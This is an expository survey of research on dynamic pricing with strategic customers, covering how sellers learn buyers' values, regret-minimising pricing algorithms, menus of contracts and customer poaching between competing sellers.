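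The curse disappears if the seller learns each buyer's exact value from her first purchase. If the seller learns only the date of that purchase, a customer who waits joins a group that pays a lower price forever. If it learns her exact value, she pays that value on every later purchase no matter when she first buys, so waiting gains her only a better introductory price. Laussel and colleagues find that shorter periods then raise profit, towards twice what a flat price would earn. A little information about customers can therefore be worse for the seller than none, while full information is better than either.

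### Values that change

In these models, a customer's value stays fixed, so revealing a high value today reveals it for all later rounds. If her value changed over time, a purchase would reveal less about her future value, and the seller might find it easier to learn.

Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, study this possibility with two periods and no discounting. In each period, a customer has a high value with probability λ and a low value otherwise. Each customer's λ is fixed across periods, and she knows it but the seller doesn't. A purchase at a high price suggests that her λ is high and that she will probably have a high value again.

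Suppose the high value is 1, the low value is 0.52, and λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If customers are myopic, the seller should experiment. Charging 0.52 twice earns 1.04, while opening at 1, then keeping that price for buyers and offering 0.52 to those who refused, earns 1.09.

If customers are strategic, those the seller most wants to identify refuse to buy. A customer with a high λ expects to have a high value next time too, so she gains the most from a low second price. She therefore refuses a high first price even if her value today is 1. At a price of 0.6, only customers with a value of 1 today and a λ below 0.83 buy. A somewhat higher price drives away more of those with a high λ, so a purchase becomes an even weaker sign of a high λ. No first price above 0.52 earns more than 0.86 over the two periods, so the seller charges 0.52 both times and learns nothing.

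Loginova and Taylor prove that the seller never chooses a first price that yields useful information in the equilibrium that is best for it. If the low value is at least as large as the average λ, the seller charges the low value twice. If the low value is smaller, the seller charges 1 in the second period whatever happens in the first.

They also find an equilibrium that is worse for the seller, in which some customers refuse a price below their value. A customer whose value is 0.52 today, but whose λ is high, may refuse a price of 0.5 to show that today's value is low. Someone with a value of 1 would have bought, so the seller believes her and offers a low price next time.

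In the example, the seller prevents this by opening at 0.43, although no customer has a value below 0.52. At that price, so many low-value customers would buy anyway that the seller no longer charges 1 after a purchase, and customers gain nothing by refusing. Everyone buys, so the seller again learns nothing, and it earns 0.95.

The seller does sometimes learn in this worse equilibrium. In one of Loginova and Taylor's examples, high values of λ are more common, and both the average λ and the low value are two thirds. The seller opens at a price of two thirds, and only customers with a high value today buy. It learns as much as one purchase can reveal and earns 1.20, less than the 1.33 it would earn in the better equilibrium, where it learns nothing.

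Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, first show why a seller that can commit benefits from changing values. Suppose a customer's value is drawn independently each period and is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 2. A flat price of 1 earns 2 over two periods. The seller can instead charge 1.5 in the first period and promise a second-period price of 1 to those who buy and 2 to everyone else. All customers accept, because the extra 0.5 buys them the right to a low price before they know their next value, so the seller earns 2.5.

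This plan requires a lower second price for buyers than for refusers. If high values today make high values tomorrow more likely, a seller without commitment wants to charge buyers more. Banchio and Yang prove that such a seller earns no more over two periods than it would by posting both prices in advance, however strongly the two values are related. If values in the two periods follow the same distribution, it cannot earn more than it would by charging the usual monopoly price in both.

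The proof needs three assumptions about values. A higher value today must make higher values tomorrow more likely. An extra dollar of value today must raise tomorrow's expected value by less than 1/δ dollars. The distribution must meet a regularity condition common in work on pricing.

Banchio and Yang also restrict what the seller may believe after a choice that no customer should have made. The seller must attribute the choice to the customer who had the most to gain from it. They construct an example without this restriction in which an implausible belief lets the seller keep the high price for refusers and earn the full 2.5.

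John Kennan found in 2001 that a seller can learn in equilibrium when a customer's value switches between two levels over time. Banchio and Yang's result suggests that such learning is possible but not profitable. Learning may be profitable if a high value today makes a low value tomorrow more likely, as it might for products that replace one another.

### A mixture of myopic and strategic customers

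A seller that learns nothing from strategic customers might still learn from myopic ones. Patel and colleagues study a seller that faces both and can't tell them apart. In their two-period model, with evenly spread values and no discounting, the equilibrium depends on the share of strategic customers as follows.

| Share of strategic customers | First price | Price to buyers | Price to refusers | Revenue |
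|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| 37% | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.324 | 0.500 |
| Just below 63% | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.366 | 0.436 |
| Just above 63% | 0.267 | 0.604 | 0.240 or 0.302 | 0.436 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

When fewer than 63 percent of customers are strategic, the seller opens with a high price aimed at the myopic ones. Just below that share, many strategic customers hold back, buying at the first price of 0.558 only if their value is above 0.83. At about 63 percent, the seller loses too much revenue from customers who wait, so it cuts the first price by more than half to persuade more of them to buy.

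Since a flat price would earn 0.5, the records pay only if fewer than about 37 percent of customers are strategic.

When more than 63 percent of customers are strategic, the myopic ones reduce the seller's revenue. The seller earns 0.45 if all customers are strategic, but 0.436 if 37 percent are myopic. At that point a myopic customer still brings in slightly more on average than a strategic one, 0.439 compared with 0.434. Myopic customers hurt the seller because they make a refusal stronger evidence of a low value. When everyone is strategic, many who refuse have values above the first price and are only waiting, but a myopic customer who refuses has a value below it. This tempts the seller to offer a deeper discount. Strategic customers benefit, and the seller has to lower its first price to compete with the discount it may offer later.

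The seller also has to randomise after a refusal. Strategic customers at the cutoff are indifferent only if the expected second price equals the first price, 0.267. But once a customer has refused, the seller does better than 0.267 by charging either 0.240, which some myopic refusers will pay, or 0.302, which earns more from the strategic ones. It mixes these two prices so that the average is 0.267.

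Patel and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every distribution of values they consider, not only evenly spread ones. Once the share of strategic customers is high enough, the seller prices mainly for them, and its revenue rises as more customers become strategic. They assume that there are two periods without discounting, that being strategic is unrelated to a customer's value, that values cover the whole range from 0 to 1 without gaps or clusters, and that revenue is a strictly concave function of price. The figure of 63 percent applies only to evenly spread values. If the seller can commit to its prices, more strategic customers always mean less revenue.

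### Why a few myopic customers matter more in an endless relationship

Patel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion for the seller when the rounds continue forever. If there is any chance that a customer is myopic and has a positive value, the seller can't give the product away forever in equilibrium, because it could charge a small positive price and collect it from the myopic customers, whatever the others did. This rules out the version of the no-learning equilibrium with a price of zero.

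They construct an alternative for customers who are equally likely to value the product at 1, 10 or 20. Almost all customers are strategic, and δ is two thirds. The seller opens at a price of 2, and the only strategic customers who accept are those who value the product at 20. From then on, the seller charges 10 to those who bought and 1 to those who refused.

A customer with a value of 20 who accepts gains 18 at once and 10 in each later round. Those later gains are worth 20 today, so her total is 38. If she refuses, she gains 19 in every later round, which is also worth 38, so she is willing to accept. A customer with a value of 10 would gain 8 at once and nothing later by accepting, but 18 by refusing.

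The seller earns 8.67 on average, compared with 3 in the no-learning equilibrium and 20 under full commitment. It learns something about strategic customers even though δ is above one half. This was impossible in the two-value example, where a customer who revealed a high value paid that full value from then on, but here a customer who reveals a value of 20 pays only 10.

The seller would like to charge her 20, but she would refuse. A buyer at the opening price of 2 could also be a myopic customer with a value of 10. If the seller asks for 20 and she refuses, it lowers the price to 10, so by refusing she gives up one purchase and saves 10 in every later round. The seller knows this and asks for 10 straight away.

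Patel and colleagues generalise the example to equilibria in which strategic customers follow cutoffs and two conditions hold whenever the customer's past choices could have been those of a myopic one:

- The seller's price stays within the range of values that a myopic customer with the same history might have.
- The seller earns at least as much from then on as it would by charging the lowest value in that range forever and always selling.

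In any such equilibrium, the seller's total revenue is at least

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,p\left(1-F\!\left(\frac{p}{1-\delta}\right)\right)$$

for every price p that is a possible value. To see why, suppose the seller first asks for slightly more than p, and then for p if the customer refuses. A myopic customer who refused the higher price and accepted p must have a value between the two. The first condition therefore prevents the seller from ever charging someone with this history noticeably more than p. A strategic customer can accept p without fear of a large increase, and gains about (v − p)/(1 − δ). The most she could hope for by refusing is to get the product for free from the next round on, which is worth δv/(1 − δ). So she accepts if her value is above p/(1 − δ).

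The bound doesn't depend on how many customers are myopic, and it holds even if myopic customers tend to have higher or lower values than strategic ones, as long as both groups have the same range of possible values. For continuously spread values that meet a regularity condition, it guarantees the seller a fraction δ(1 − δ) of what it could earn from strategic customers if it could commit. If values come in steps, the guarantee is lower by an amount that depends on the size of the steps.

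Patel and colleagues describe this as approximating the revenue under commitment, but the theorem guarantees only 25 percent of that revenue when δ is 0.5, 9 percent when δ is 0.9 and 1 percent when δ is 0.99. Actual revenue can be higher, as in the three-value example, where the seller earns 43 percent. The theorem also applies only to equilibria that meet the two conditions, and the three-value example shows only that they can be met in one case.

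The conflict with Hart and Tirole's prediction comes mainly from the last round. If everyone knows when the relationship will end, a customer with a known value of 20 accepts any price up to 20 in the last round, so the seller charges 20 whatever happened before. She then gains nothing by refusing 20 in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the one in which she revealed her value. She would lose all later gains by revealing it, so she doesn't do so until the end is near. Without a last round, she can keep refusing to pay her full value, and a seller that expects this may accept a lower price.

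This is also why adding myopic customers has opposite effects in the two models. In the two-period model, myopic customers give strategic ones a more believable excuse for refusing to buy, and the seller has no time left to benefit. In the endless model, they give the seller a reason to keep charging past buyers a moderate price, which makes buying safer.

The conflict with Immorlica and colleagues comes from their third requirement. In the three-value example, the seller knows that a strategic buyer's value is 20 and charges her 10, which the requirement forbids. Yet almost the same strategies form an equilibrium even if no customers are myopic. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the requirement with a test that would keep equilibria that also work when a few customers are myopic. This seems more reasonable, since a real seller can rarely be certain that every customer looks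 ahead. But the new test doesn't guarantee much revenue from very patient customers, and a seller that could commit to a flat price would still earn more.

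## Sellers who commit to a pricing algorithm: making deception unprofitable

A seller that can't commit may end up charging patient customers its lowest price in almost every round. A seller that can commit to a pricing rule does better, as long as its customers are less patient than it is. Computer scientists have studied this case mainly with advertising exchanges in mind, the automated markets where websites sell advertising space. Many auctions on these exchanges attract only one bidder, so the website's minimum price works like a posted price. The same advertiser may see thousands of these offers in a day.

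In the standard model, a customer has a fixed value v, which the seller knows only to be between 0 and 1. Before the first of T rounds, the seller publishes an algorithm that sets each price from the customer's earlier choices. The customer then picks the responses that maximize her total gain, discounted by a factor of γ per round. The seller doesn't discount. The customer's discount can reflect impatience or, as Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, doubt about whether she will still be there in later rounds. These results assume that she works out her best response to the whole algorithm instead of using a learning rule of her own.

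*Strategic regret* is the revenue the seller would earn by knowing her value, minus what the algorithm earns from her:

$$\text{regret}=Tv-\text{revenue}.$$

Amin and colleagues introduced strategic regret because ordinary regret is misleading when the customer is strategic. Ordinary regret compares the seller's revenue with that of the best fixed price, given the choices the customer made. If a customer with a value of 0.8 accepts only prices up to 0.1, the best fixed price appears to be 0.1. An algorithm that settles on 0.1 then has almost no ordinary regret, but it collects only an eighth of her value, so its strategic regret is 0.7 per round. An algorithm counts as successful if its strategic regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the customer's value.

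How much the customer can gain by lying depends on her *effective horizon*,

$$T_\gamma=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the value to her, at the start, of gaining 1 in every round. In a long relationship it is close to 10 if γ is 0.9 and close to 100 if γ is 0.99. If she doesn't discount, it equals T.

### Why some regret is unavoidable

Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing algorithm, there is some customer value at which the seller's regret is at least T_γ/12. The proof turns the relationship into a single sale. The customer reports a value b, and the seller works out which offers a customer with that value would receive and accept over the T rounds. The seller then picks one of the T rounds at random, weighting earlier rounds more heavily according to γ, and applies that round's price and outcome. The customer's expected gain is her discounted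 gain from the full relationship divided by T_γ. Since her responses in the full relationship were the best ones for her true value, she can't gain by reporting a different value.

In a single sale where customers do best by reporting their true value, the seller can't collect close to the full value from every customer. If it almost always sold to customers with a value of 0.5 for almost 0.5, a customer with a value of 1 could report 0.5 and keep about half her value. Amin and colleagues show that the seller falls short by at least 1/12 for some value, and multiplying by T_γ gives the bound. The seller's actual loss counts later rounds in full, but they prove that counting them this way can't make the loss smaller.

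If the customer doesn't discount, the bound is T/12, so the seller's average loss per round never disappears. The seller can still learn her value, for example by drawing every price at random without looking at her record. She would then have no reason to lie, and her choices would soon show what she is willing to pay. But the seller can't profit from this information, because if its algorithm used it to set later prices, she would respond differently from the start.

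### How slow learning deters lies

The seller can make lying unprofitable for an impatient customer by reacting slowly. Suppose her value is 0.6, γ is 0.9 and the price is 0.5. The seller keeps this price for D rounds and then lowers it only if she has refused every time.

Refusing costs her a gain of 0.1 in each of the D rounds, which is worth 1 − 0.9^D at the start. The most she could get in return is the product for free in every later round, worth 6 × 0.9^D. Even if buying meant that she gained nothing after the first D rounds, she would still buy as long as

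$$1-0.9^D\ \ge\ 6\times 0.9^D.$$

At D = 18, lying could still be profitable, because it costs the customer 0.850 and might gain her 0.901. At D = 19, it costs her 0.865 and gains her at most 0.811, so 19 refusals are enough to deter her.

Deterring a more patient customer takes a longer wait. With γ at 0.99, the same calculation gives 194 refusals. The wait must also be longer if her value is closer to the price. At γ = 0.9, deterring a customer with a value of 0.51 takes 38 refusals. No number of refusals deters everyone, because a customer whose value is barely above the price gives up almost nothing by refusing.

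The seller also loses money by waiting. A customer who actually values the product at 0.4 also refuses 19 times, so the seller misses 19 sales, worth a total of 7.6 to her, before it tries a lower price. Designing an algorithm largely means deterring lies without losing too many sales to honest refusals.

Haghtalab and colleagues state the principle for a broad class of problems in which one side announces a policy and the other responds. If a choice can't affect the seller's behaviour for D rounds, a customer gains at most γ^D/(1 − γ) by lying. With γ at 0.9 and a delay of 44 rounds, this bound is below 0.1, so she will never give up more than 0.1 in a round to mislead the seller. The seller then needs a learning method that tolerates errors of that size.

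### From falling prices to fast search

Amin and colleagues' first algorithm starts at a price of 1 and cuts it by a small percentage after each refusal. Once the customer buys, the price never changes again. For 10,000 rounds, they recommend cutting the price by about 1 percent each time.

A myopic customer with a value of 0.6 would start buying after 52 refusals, at a price of 0.596. A strategic customer with the same value and γ = 0.9 refuses for a little longer, because each extra refusal lowers every later price. She refuses 60 times and then pays 0.550 in each of the remaining 9,940 rounds. The seller's regret is about 530, or 0.05 per round.

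In general, this algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to T_γ√T. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that no algorithm of this kind can avoid the √T factor, even with a myopic customer. If the seller works down through n prices, it can lose around n sales. The prices are about 1/n apart, so it also loses about T/n by settling on a price below the customer's value. The total loss is smallest when n is close to √T.

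Mohri and Muñoz Medina's own algorithm is Kleinberg and Leighton's step-by-step search, except that the seller offers a refused price r times before moving on. A customer who accepts faces a higher price immediately, so she gives up less by refusing than in the example above. At an opening price of 0.5, their condition guarantees honesty from the customer with a value of 0.6 only after 44 refusals, instead of 19.

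The search has only about five stages in 10,000 rounds, so the seller repeats few prices. With r set at 77, the bound on regret for this customer is about 265, half of what the falling price actually loses. The seller has to know T and an upper limit on γ to choose r.

Alexey Drutsa removed the need to know T in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017). Mohri and Muñoz Medina's seller, like Kleinberg and Leighton's, never charges more than a price the customer has refused, so a customer whose value is slightly above that price can still lie at the start and pay too little from then on. A seller that knows T can choose r large enough to keep this loss small, but without knowing T it can't, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

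Drutsa's algorithm lets the seller revisit a refused price. After r refusals, the seller returns to the last price the customer accepted and charges it for many rounds, during which her choices don't affect later prices. The seller then searches upwards again in smaller steps and may go above the price she refused, so an early lie lowers the price only temporarily. With γ at 0.9 and r at 29, regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 123 for the customer with a value of 0.6.

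For a fixed γ, this bound grows only with log log T, which in base 2 is 3.7 for 10,000 rounds and 4.3 for a million. Kleinberg and Leighton proved that regret must grow at least this fast for any algorithm that posts one price per round, even when customers are myopic. A refined analysis in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) reduces the number of times the seller must repeat a refused price, for example from 72 to 59 at γ = 0.95.

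The same paper presents a version in which the price never falls. The seller starts at zero and moves to the next, higher price when the customer buys. A customer with a value of 0.7 who sees a price of 0.5 knows that if she buys, the next price will be 1. She refuses 0.5 for r rounds to show that she won't pay more. The seller then sells to her at 0.5 for a long time before testing a smaller increase.

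The wait r must be short enough that she doesn't prefer to buy once at 0.5 and then leave, but long enough that customers who would pay the next price can't profit by pretending they wouldn't. At γ = 0.9, Drutsa's conditions allow between 16 and 21 refusals. This version works only when γ is above about 0.62. Drutsa's *Weakly Consistent Optimal Pricing Algorithms in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyer* (2018) shows that never lowering the price is almost a requirement for success among algorithms that never cross back over a price once they move away from it.

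*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) extends the approach to auctions with several strategic bidders, each with a fixed value, and again gets regret of order log log T.

Haghtalab and colleagues improve the bound for patient customers. A simple way to delay the seller's reaction is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, so that each choice affects only the price D rounds later. But each copy learns separately, which multiplies the regret by D. Their seller instead plans prices in batches and learns from a whole batch at once, so the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. In their model of pricing with unknown demand, they also adapt the method to a seller that doesn't know γ. This seller tries several delays, each longer than the last, but has higher regret than one that knows γ.

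The table shows how each bound grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Algorithm | Any γ below 1 | Fixed γ |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | T_γ √T | √T |
| Mohri and Muñoz Medina | T_γ log T log log T | log T log log T |
| Drutsa | T_γ log T_γ log log T | log log T |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | log T + T_γ log T_γ | log T |
| Zuo | T_γ | constant |

### Two contracts instead of one price

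The last row describes *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026), in which the seller offers a choice of two contracts in every round. One gives the customer the whole product, and the other gives her only part of it at a lower price. The part can be a share of a divisible product, a lower level of service, or a chance of receiving the product.

A menu can reveal more about a customer's value than a single price can, because the customer chooses how much to buy. If the seller charges a²/2 for a share a of the product, a customer with value v gains va − a²/2, which is largest when a equals v. A myopic customer would therefore reveal her value in one round. A strategic customer would choose a smaller share to hide her value, so Zuo's seller repeatedly offers her a simpler choice.

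The seller keeps an interval that contains the customer's value. Call its lowest point a, its width δ and its midpoint m. The two contracts are:

- **Partial:** a share 1 − δ of the product for (1 − δ)a.
- **Full:** the whole product for a + δ²/2.

The difference between her gain from the full contract and her gain from the partial one is

$$\left(v-a-\frac{\delta^2}{2}\right)-(1-\delta)(v-a)=\delta(v-m).$$

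She therefore prefers the full contract if her value is above the midpoint and the partial one if it is below.

The seller offers the same menu for a whole phase of many rounds. If the customer ever switches contracts within a phase, the seller never sells to her again. So to mislead the seller, she would have to take the worse contract in every round of the phase. If her value is at least δ/8 from the midpoint, she would lose at least δ²/8 per round, and the seller makes the phase long enough for her total loss to exceed anything she could gain later.

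At the end of the phase, the seller keeps the half of the interval that the customer chose, plus δ/8 beyond the midpoint. A customer whose value is close to the midpoint may still lie, but her value stays inside the new interval whichever contract she picks.

If a customer has a value of 0.6, γ is 0.9, and she takes the contract that is better for her at the time, the first four phases look like this. The phase lengths come from Zuo's formula, with its free constant set to 1/8.

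| Interval | Rounds | Partial contract | Price of full contract | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 21 | nothing, for nothing | 0.500 | full |
| 0.375 to 1 | 30 | 37.5% for 0.141 | 0.570 | partial |
| 0.375 to 0.766 | 38 | 60.9% for 0.229 | 0.451 | full |
| 0.521 to 0.766 | 47 | 75.6% for 0.394 | 0.551 | partial |

The first menu is just a posted price of 0.5. Menus do better than prices because the partial contract grows to include almost the whole product as the interval narrows. A customer who turns down the full contract then still buys most of the product, so the seller loses at most 2δ per round.

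Each phase shrinks the interval to five eighths of its width, and at γ = 0.9 each phase is only about nine rounds longer than the one before, so the loss per phase soon becomes tiny. The total loss for this customer is about 51, nearly all of it in the first 1,000 rounds, and would be almost the same over a million rounds.

Zuo also proves that regret under any menu is at least proportional to T_γ. Suppose the customer's value is either 0.5 or 1, and the seller's algorithm gives the low-value customer the product in a share s of the rounds, weighted by γ. The seller loses at least 0.5(1 − s)T_γ on missed sales to this customer. A high-value customer could gain at least 0.5sT_γ by imitating the low-value one, so the seller has to give up at least that much to the high-value customer. Serving the low-value customer less often reduces the second loss but increases the first. The larger of the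 two bounds is smallest when s is one half, so regret is at least T_γ/4 for one of the two customers.

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but differ in size. At γ = 0.9 the lower bound is 2.5, far below the 51 in the example, so a better menu may well exist. The scheme also depends heavily on commitment, because a seller that could reconsider would not want to turn away forever a customer who had once switched contracts.

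The seller doesn't need to ask customers for their values. Zuo shows that any scheme in which a customer reports her value at the start has an equivalent that uses only menus and earns at least as much revenue. The main obstacle is that a menu has one price for each contract, while the original scheme may charge customers different amounts for the same contract. The seller can instead charge everyone the lowest of these amounts now and add the rest of each customer's amount to her bill in the next round, with interest at her discount rate. At γ = 0.9, $1 of postponed payment becomes $1.11.

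### When the seller is no more patient than the customer

These gains depend on the difference in patience. If both sides discount at the same rate and the seller knows how values are distributed, no dynamic scheme earns more than the best single price in every round. Earlier sections showed this for two periods and for two kinds of customer, and the single-sale argument extends it to any number of rounds. With equal discounting, the single sale preserves the seller's average revenue as well as the customer's average gain. The most profitable way to make a single sale is to post one price, so the seller cannot do better than posting that price in every round.

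*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this the No Learning Theorem. Zuo uses an older name, *false dynamics*.

A seller who is more patient than the customer can gain far more from that difference than from better pricing. In an example that Zuo takes from Tilman Börgers, the seller lends the customer $1 in the first round and collects repayment in the last. At γ = 0.9, a customer would agree to repay almost $34,000 after 99 rounds. Zuo rules out such loans by letting the customer leave at any time, because a customer who had borrowed would leave before repaying.

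Albert and colleagues ask whether the theorem also holds outside ordinary pricing. They keep the assumptions of equal patience and full commitment, and show that the theorem fails under a small restriction on prices. Suppose a customer's value is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. The best single price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average, and no dynamic scheme beats it.

Now suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. It can also charge an average of 35 by drawing a price of 22 with probability 2/3 or 61 with probability 1/3, if the customer must decide before the draw. Offering this draw in every round is its best fixed policy and earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can earn 26.2 per round by starting at 61, keeping that price for a buyer and offering the average of 35 to anyone who refused. A customer with a value of 96 gains 35 in each round by buying at 61, a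 total of 70. Refusing at first would gain her only 61 later, so she buys in both rounds.

Learning helps here because the seller can't charge the high-value customer her full value of 96. At a price of 61 she gains 35 by buying, and she would have to give up that gain to lie. At a price of 96 she would lose nothing by refusing to buy. The dynamic scheme recovers part of the revenue the seller loses by being unable to charge 96, but it still earns less than 32.

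Albert and colleagues also give a general condition under which learning works. Under the best fixed policy, some group of people must respond in ways that nobody outside the group does, and the policy-maker must prefer a different policy for that group alone. The policy-maker can then use the fixed policy until the last round and switch only for people who have always responded like members of the group. Anyone outside the group would have to choose a worse response in every earlier round to benefit once, which isn't worthwhile if the relationship is long enough.

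Ordinary pricing fails this condition because some customer is always indifferent between buying and refusing at the best price, so she loses nothing by imitating customers who make the opposite choice. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, Albert and colleagues prove that the probability that learning helps approaches 1 as the number of possible types grows. Their result suggests that pricing is unusual, but it doesn't give an ordinary seller a way around the theorem.

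### A customer who imitates someone else throughout

So far the seller has moved first by publishing its algorithm. In *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (Dawkins, Han and Xu, 2021), the customer moves first. She chooses a false set of values and always acts as if they were her own. The seller has no prior information that could expose her, so it learns the false values and sets the prices that would be best for it if they were real.

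The customer can buy any quantity x at a fixed price per unit. In one example, x units are worth 64√x to her and cost the seller x² to make. If she responds honestly, the seller charges 16 per unit and she buys 4. The seller makes a profit of 48 and she gains 64.

Her best imitation is to act as if each of the first 4 units were worth 8 to her and any more were worth nothing. The seller then charges 8 per unit and still sells 4, but its profit falls to 16 and her gain rises to 96. She can't profitably pretend to value the units at less than 8, because the seller's marginal cost at 4 units is 8 and at a lower price it would make fewer than 4.

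Rising production costs therefore protect the seller. If each extra unit costs the same or less to make than the one before, the customer's best imitation leaves the seller no profit. In their example of falling unit costs, x units are worth 4x^(1/4) to the customer and cost √x to make. An honest customer buys a sixteenth of a unit and gains 1.5, while the seller makes 0.25. If she imitates someone else, she gets 16 units at cost and gains 4. Her deception increases the total gain because the seller no longer restricts sales to keep the price up.

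More flexible pricing doesn't solve the problem. Dawkins and colleagues show that letting the total price rise less than proportionally with quantity leads to the same outcome. They also construct a case in which a wider choice of pricing schemes lowers the seller's profit. Prices that fit the customer's apparent values more closely can be easier for her to manipulate. But with many different products, she may not be able to find the best imitation, since even getting reasonably close is computationally intractable in general.

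This bleak result is compatible with the algorithms above, whose sellers also start without a prior. Dawkins and colleagues leave out the time it takes to convince the seller, and that delay is what deters an impatient customer from lying. They also assume that the seller trusts whatever it learns. Even with a perfectly patient customer, a seller that could commit to a pricing algorithm would do better to ignore her record. If it drew every price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a customer with a value of 0.6 would have no reason to imitate anyone else, and the seller would earn 0.18 per round from her on average.

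### A value that changes every round

An advertiser may value one viewer more than the next. A seller that knows only how often high and low values occur can't expect to collect the full value each time. Amin and colleagues therefore measure the algorithm's regret against a lower standard, the revenue of a seller that knows this distribution and always charges the best single price.

The algorithm for this case works in phases, each twice as long as the last. The seller first offers every price on a fixed list a set number of times, then charges the price that earned the most for the rest of the phase. The customer has no reason to lie in this second part because her choices in it never affect later prices. In the first part, she might lie to get a better price later, but she would have to give up many purchases to change which price the seller picks. If T_γ grows like the fourth root of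 T, regret grows roughly like √T, while the lower bound grows like the fourth root of T.

In *Bayesian dynamic learning and pricing with strategic customers*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) study a seller that starts with more information. It knows that the customer is one of two types, each with its own distribution of values, but not which one. They show that if the seller follows an obvious policy, updating its belief after every choice and charging the best price for the current belief, a strategic customer can keep it from ever learning her type, so its regret may grow in proportion to T.

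Two proposed policies react less directly. In one, the seller updates its belief after each round only with a certain probability. In the other, it updates at regular intervals and waits until the next cycle to use what it has learned. Under both policies, the seller's uncertainty about the customer's type shrinks exponentially, and its total regret stays below a constant however long the relationship lasts.

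## Competing sellers: customer poaching and personalised products

A single seller learns from a purchase roughly how much a customer will pay. When two sellers compete, a purchase also shows both of them which one she prefers. The seller she chose can charge her more, while its rival knows that she will need a discount to switch. Economists call such discounts *poaching*. Fudenberg and Tirole (2000), in *Customer Poaching and Brand Switching*, give the example of long-distance telephone service in the United States, where about a fifth of households changed provider in 1994 and several companies soon afterwards paid one-time bonuses to people who switched.

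### Two sellers on a line of tastes

Fudenberg and Tirole arrange customers by taste along a line. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1, with customers evenly spread, seller A at 0 and seller B at 1. A customer's enjoyment of a product falls by her distance from its seller, so someone at 0.2 would pay up to 0.6 more for A's product than for B's. Production is free, tastes don't change, and everyone buys one unit from one of the sellers in each of two periods. Customers are strategic, and the sellers can't commit to later prices.

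Without records, both sellers charge 1 and each earns 0.5 per period. With records, customers below 0.5 still buy from A in the first period, and the rest buy from B. In the second period, each seller sets one price for its own past customers and another for its rival's.

Suppose A charges its past customers a price a and B offers them a price b. Customers below (1 + b − a)/2 stay with A. A's best price is then (1 + b)/2 and B's is a/2, so a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. A's customers between 1/3 and 1/2 switch to B, and equally many of B's customers switch to A, so a third of all customers switch to the product they like less.

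Each seller earns 0.222 from customers who stay and 0.056 from those it poaches, so its second-period profit is 0.278, little more than half of what it would earn without records. Without records, B is reluctant to cut its price because its keenest customers would pay less too. With records, B can offer a discount to A's customers alone, so it no longer has that reason to keep its price up, and A has to lower its own price in response.

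The first price, however, rises to 1 + δ/3. A customer in the middle of the line knows that she will switch in the second period, whichever seller she starts with. Suppose A cuts its first price enough to win 60 percent of the market. Some of A's customers now prefer B, so B doesn't need to discount as much to attract them, and its offer to them rises from 0.33 to 0.47. A's offer to B's customers falls from 0.33 to 0.20. The middle customer therefore gets a worse offer later if she chooses A first, which cancels part of the price cut. When δ is 1, a price cut wins only three quarters as many customers as it would without records, so both sellers charge 1.33.

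Over the two periods each seller earns 0.944, compared with 1 without records. If customers were myopic, the first price would stay at 1 and each seller would earn 0.778. Customers' foresight therefore helps competing sellers, but it makes records unprofitable for a single seller.

A customer who stays with her seller pays 1.33 and then 0.67, the same total as two purchases at 1. A customer at 0.5 pays 1.67 in total and gains 0.33. Customers as a group gain 0.056, after counting the poorer match for those who switch. The sellers together lose twice as much.

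Long-term contracts reduce poaching. Fudenberg and Tirole find that each seller offers these contracts alongside ordinary sales, and assume that the customers who like its product most take them. The seller can then cut its second-period price to its other customers without losing revenue on those under contract. The rival expects this and lowers its poaching price. That makes buying from the seller first more attractive to customers who plan to switch, so the seller can charge more in the first period.

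Switching is wasteful here only because tastes are fixed. Fudenberg and Tirole find that if tastes change independently from one period to the next, ordinary sales lead to the efficient amount of switching and long-term contracts lead to too little. In practice, poaching is not always a sound strategy. AT&T stopped offering $100 to new customers in 1997 after finding that the people it attracted tended to switch back and forth.

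The increase in the first price also depends on whether sellers can tell a rival's customers from newcomers. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas describe a 1999 model by Villas-Boas in which new generations keep arriving and each seller recognises only its own past customers. A seller's introductory offer then goes to both newcomers and its rival's customers, so the offer depends less on how customers were split between the sellers in the previous period. Customers become more sensitive to price again, and the price to new customers falls towards zero as everyone becomes very patient.

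### When sellers can redesign their products

Sellers can use purchase records to change their products as well as their prices. In *The Perils of Behavior-Based Personalization*, Juanjuan Zhang studies two sellers that can offer different products to people with different purchase histories, and identifies two perils.

The first is that both sellers design for the same revealed tastes, so their products become more alike. For example, suppose a customer's loss is the square of her distance from a product, and sellers keep each design within its target group's range of tastes. When they design for the whole market, they choose 0 and 1 and charge 1. When both design for the group from 0 to 0.5, their products are only 0.5 apart, and the price falls to 0.25. Across the two groups, each seller earns 0.125 in the second period instead of 0.5, even though the products suit customers better.

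The second peril comes from trying to avoid the first. If one seller served everybody in the first period, the sellers would learn nothing about tastes from purchase histories, and in the calculation above both would earn 0.5 in the second. Even with a split of 80 to 20, each would earn 0.26. A seller that is falling behind can therefore gain in the second period by letting its rival serve everybody in the first.

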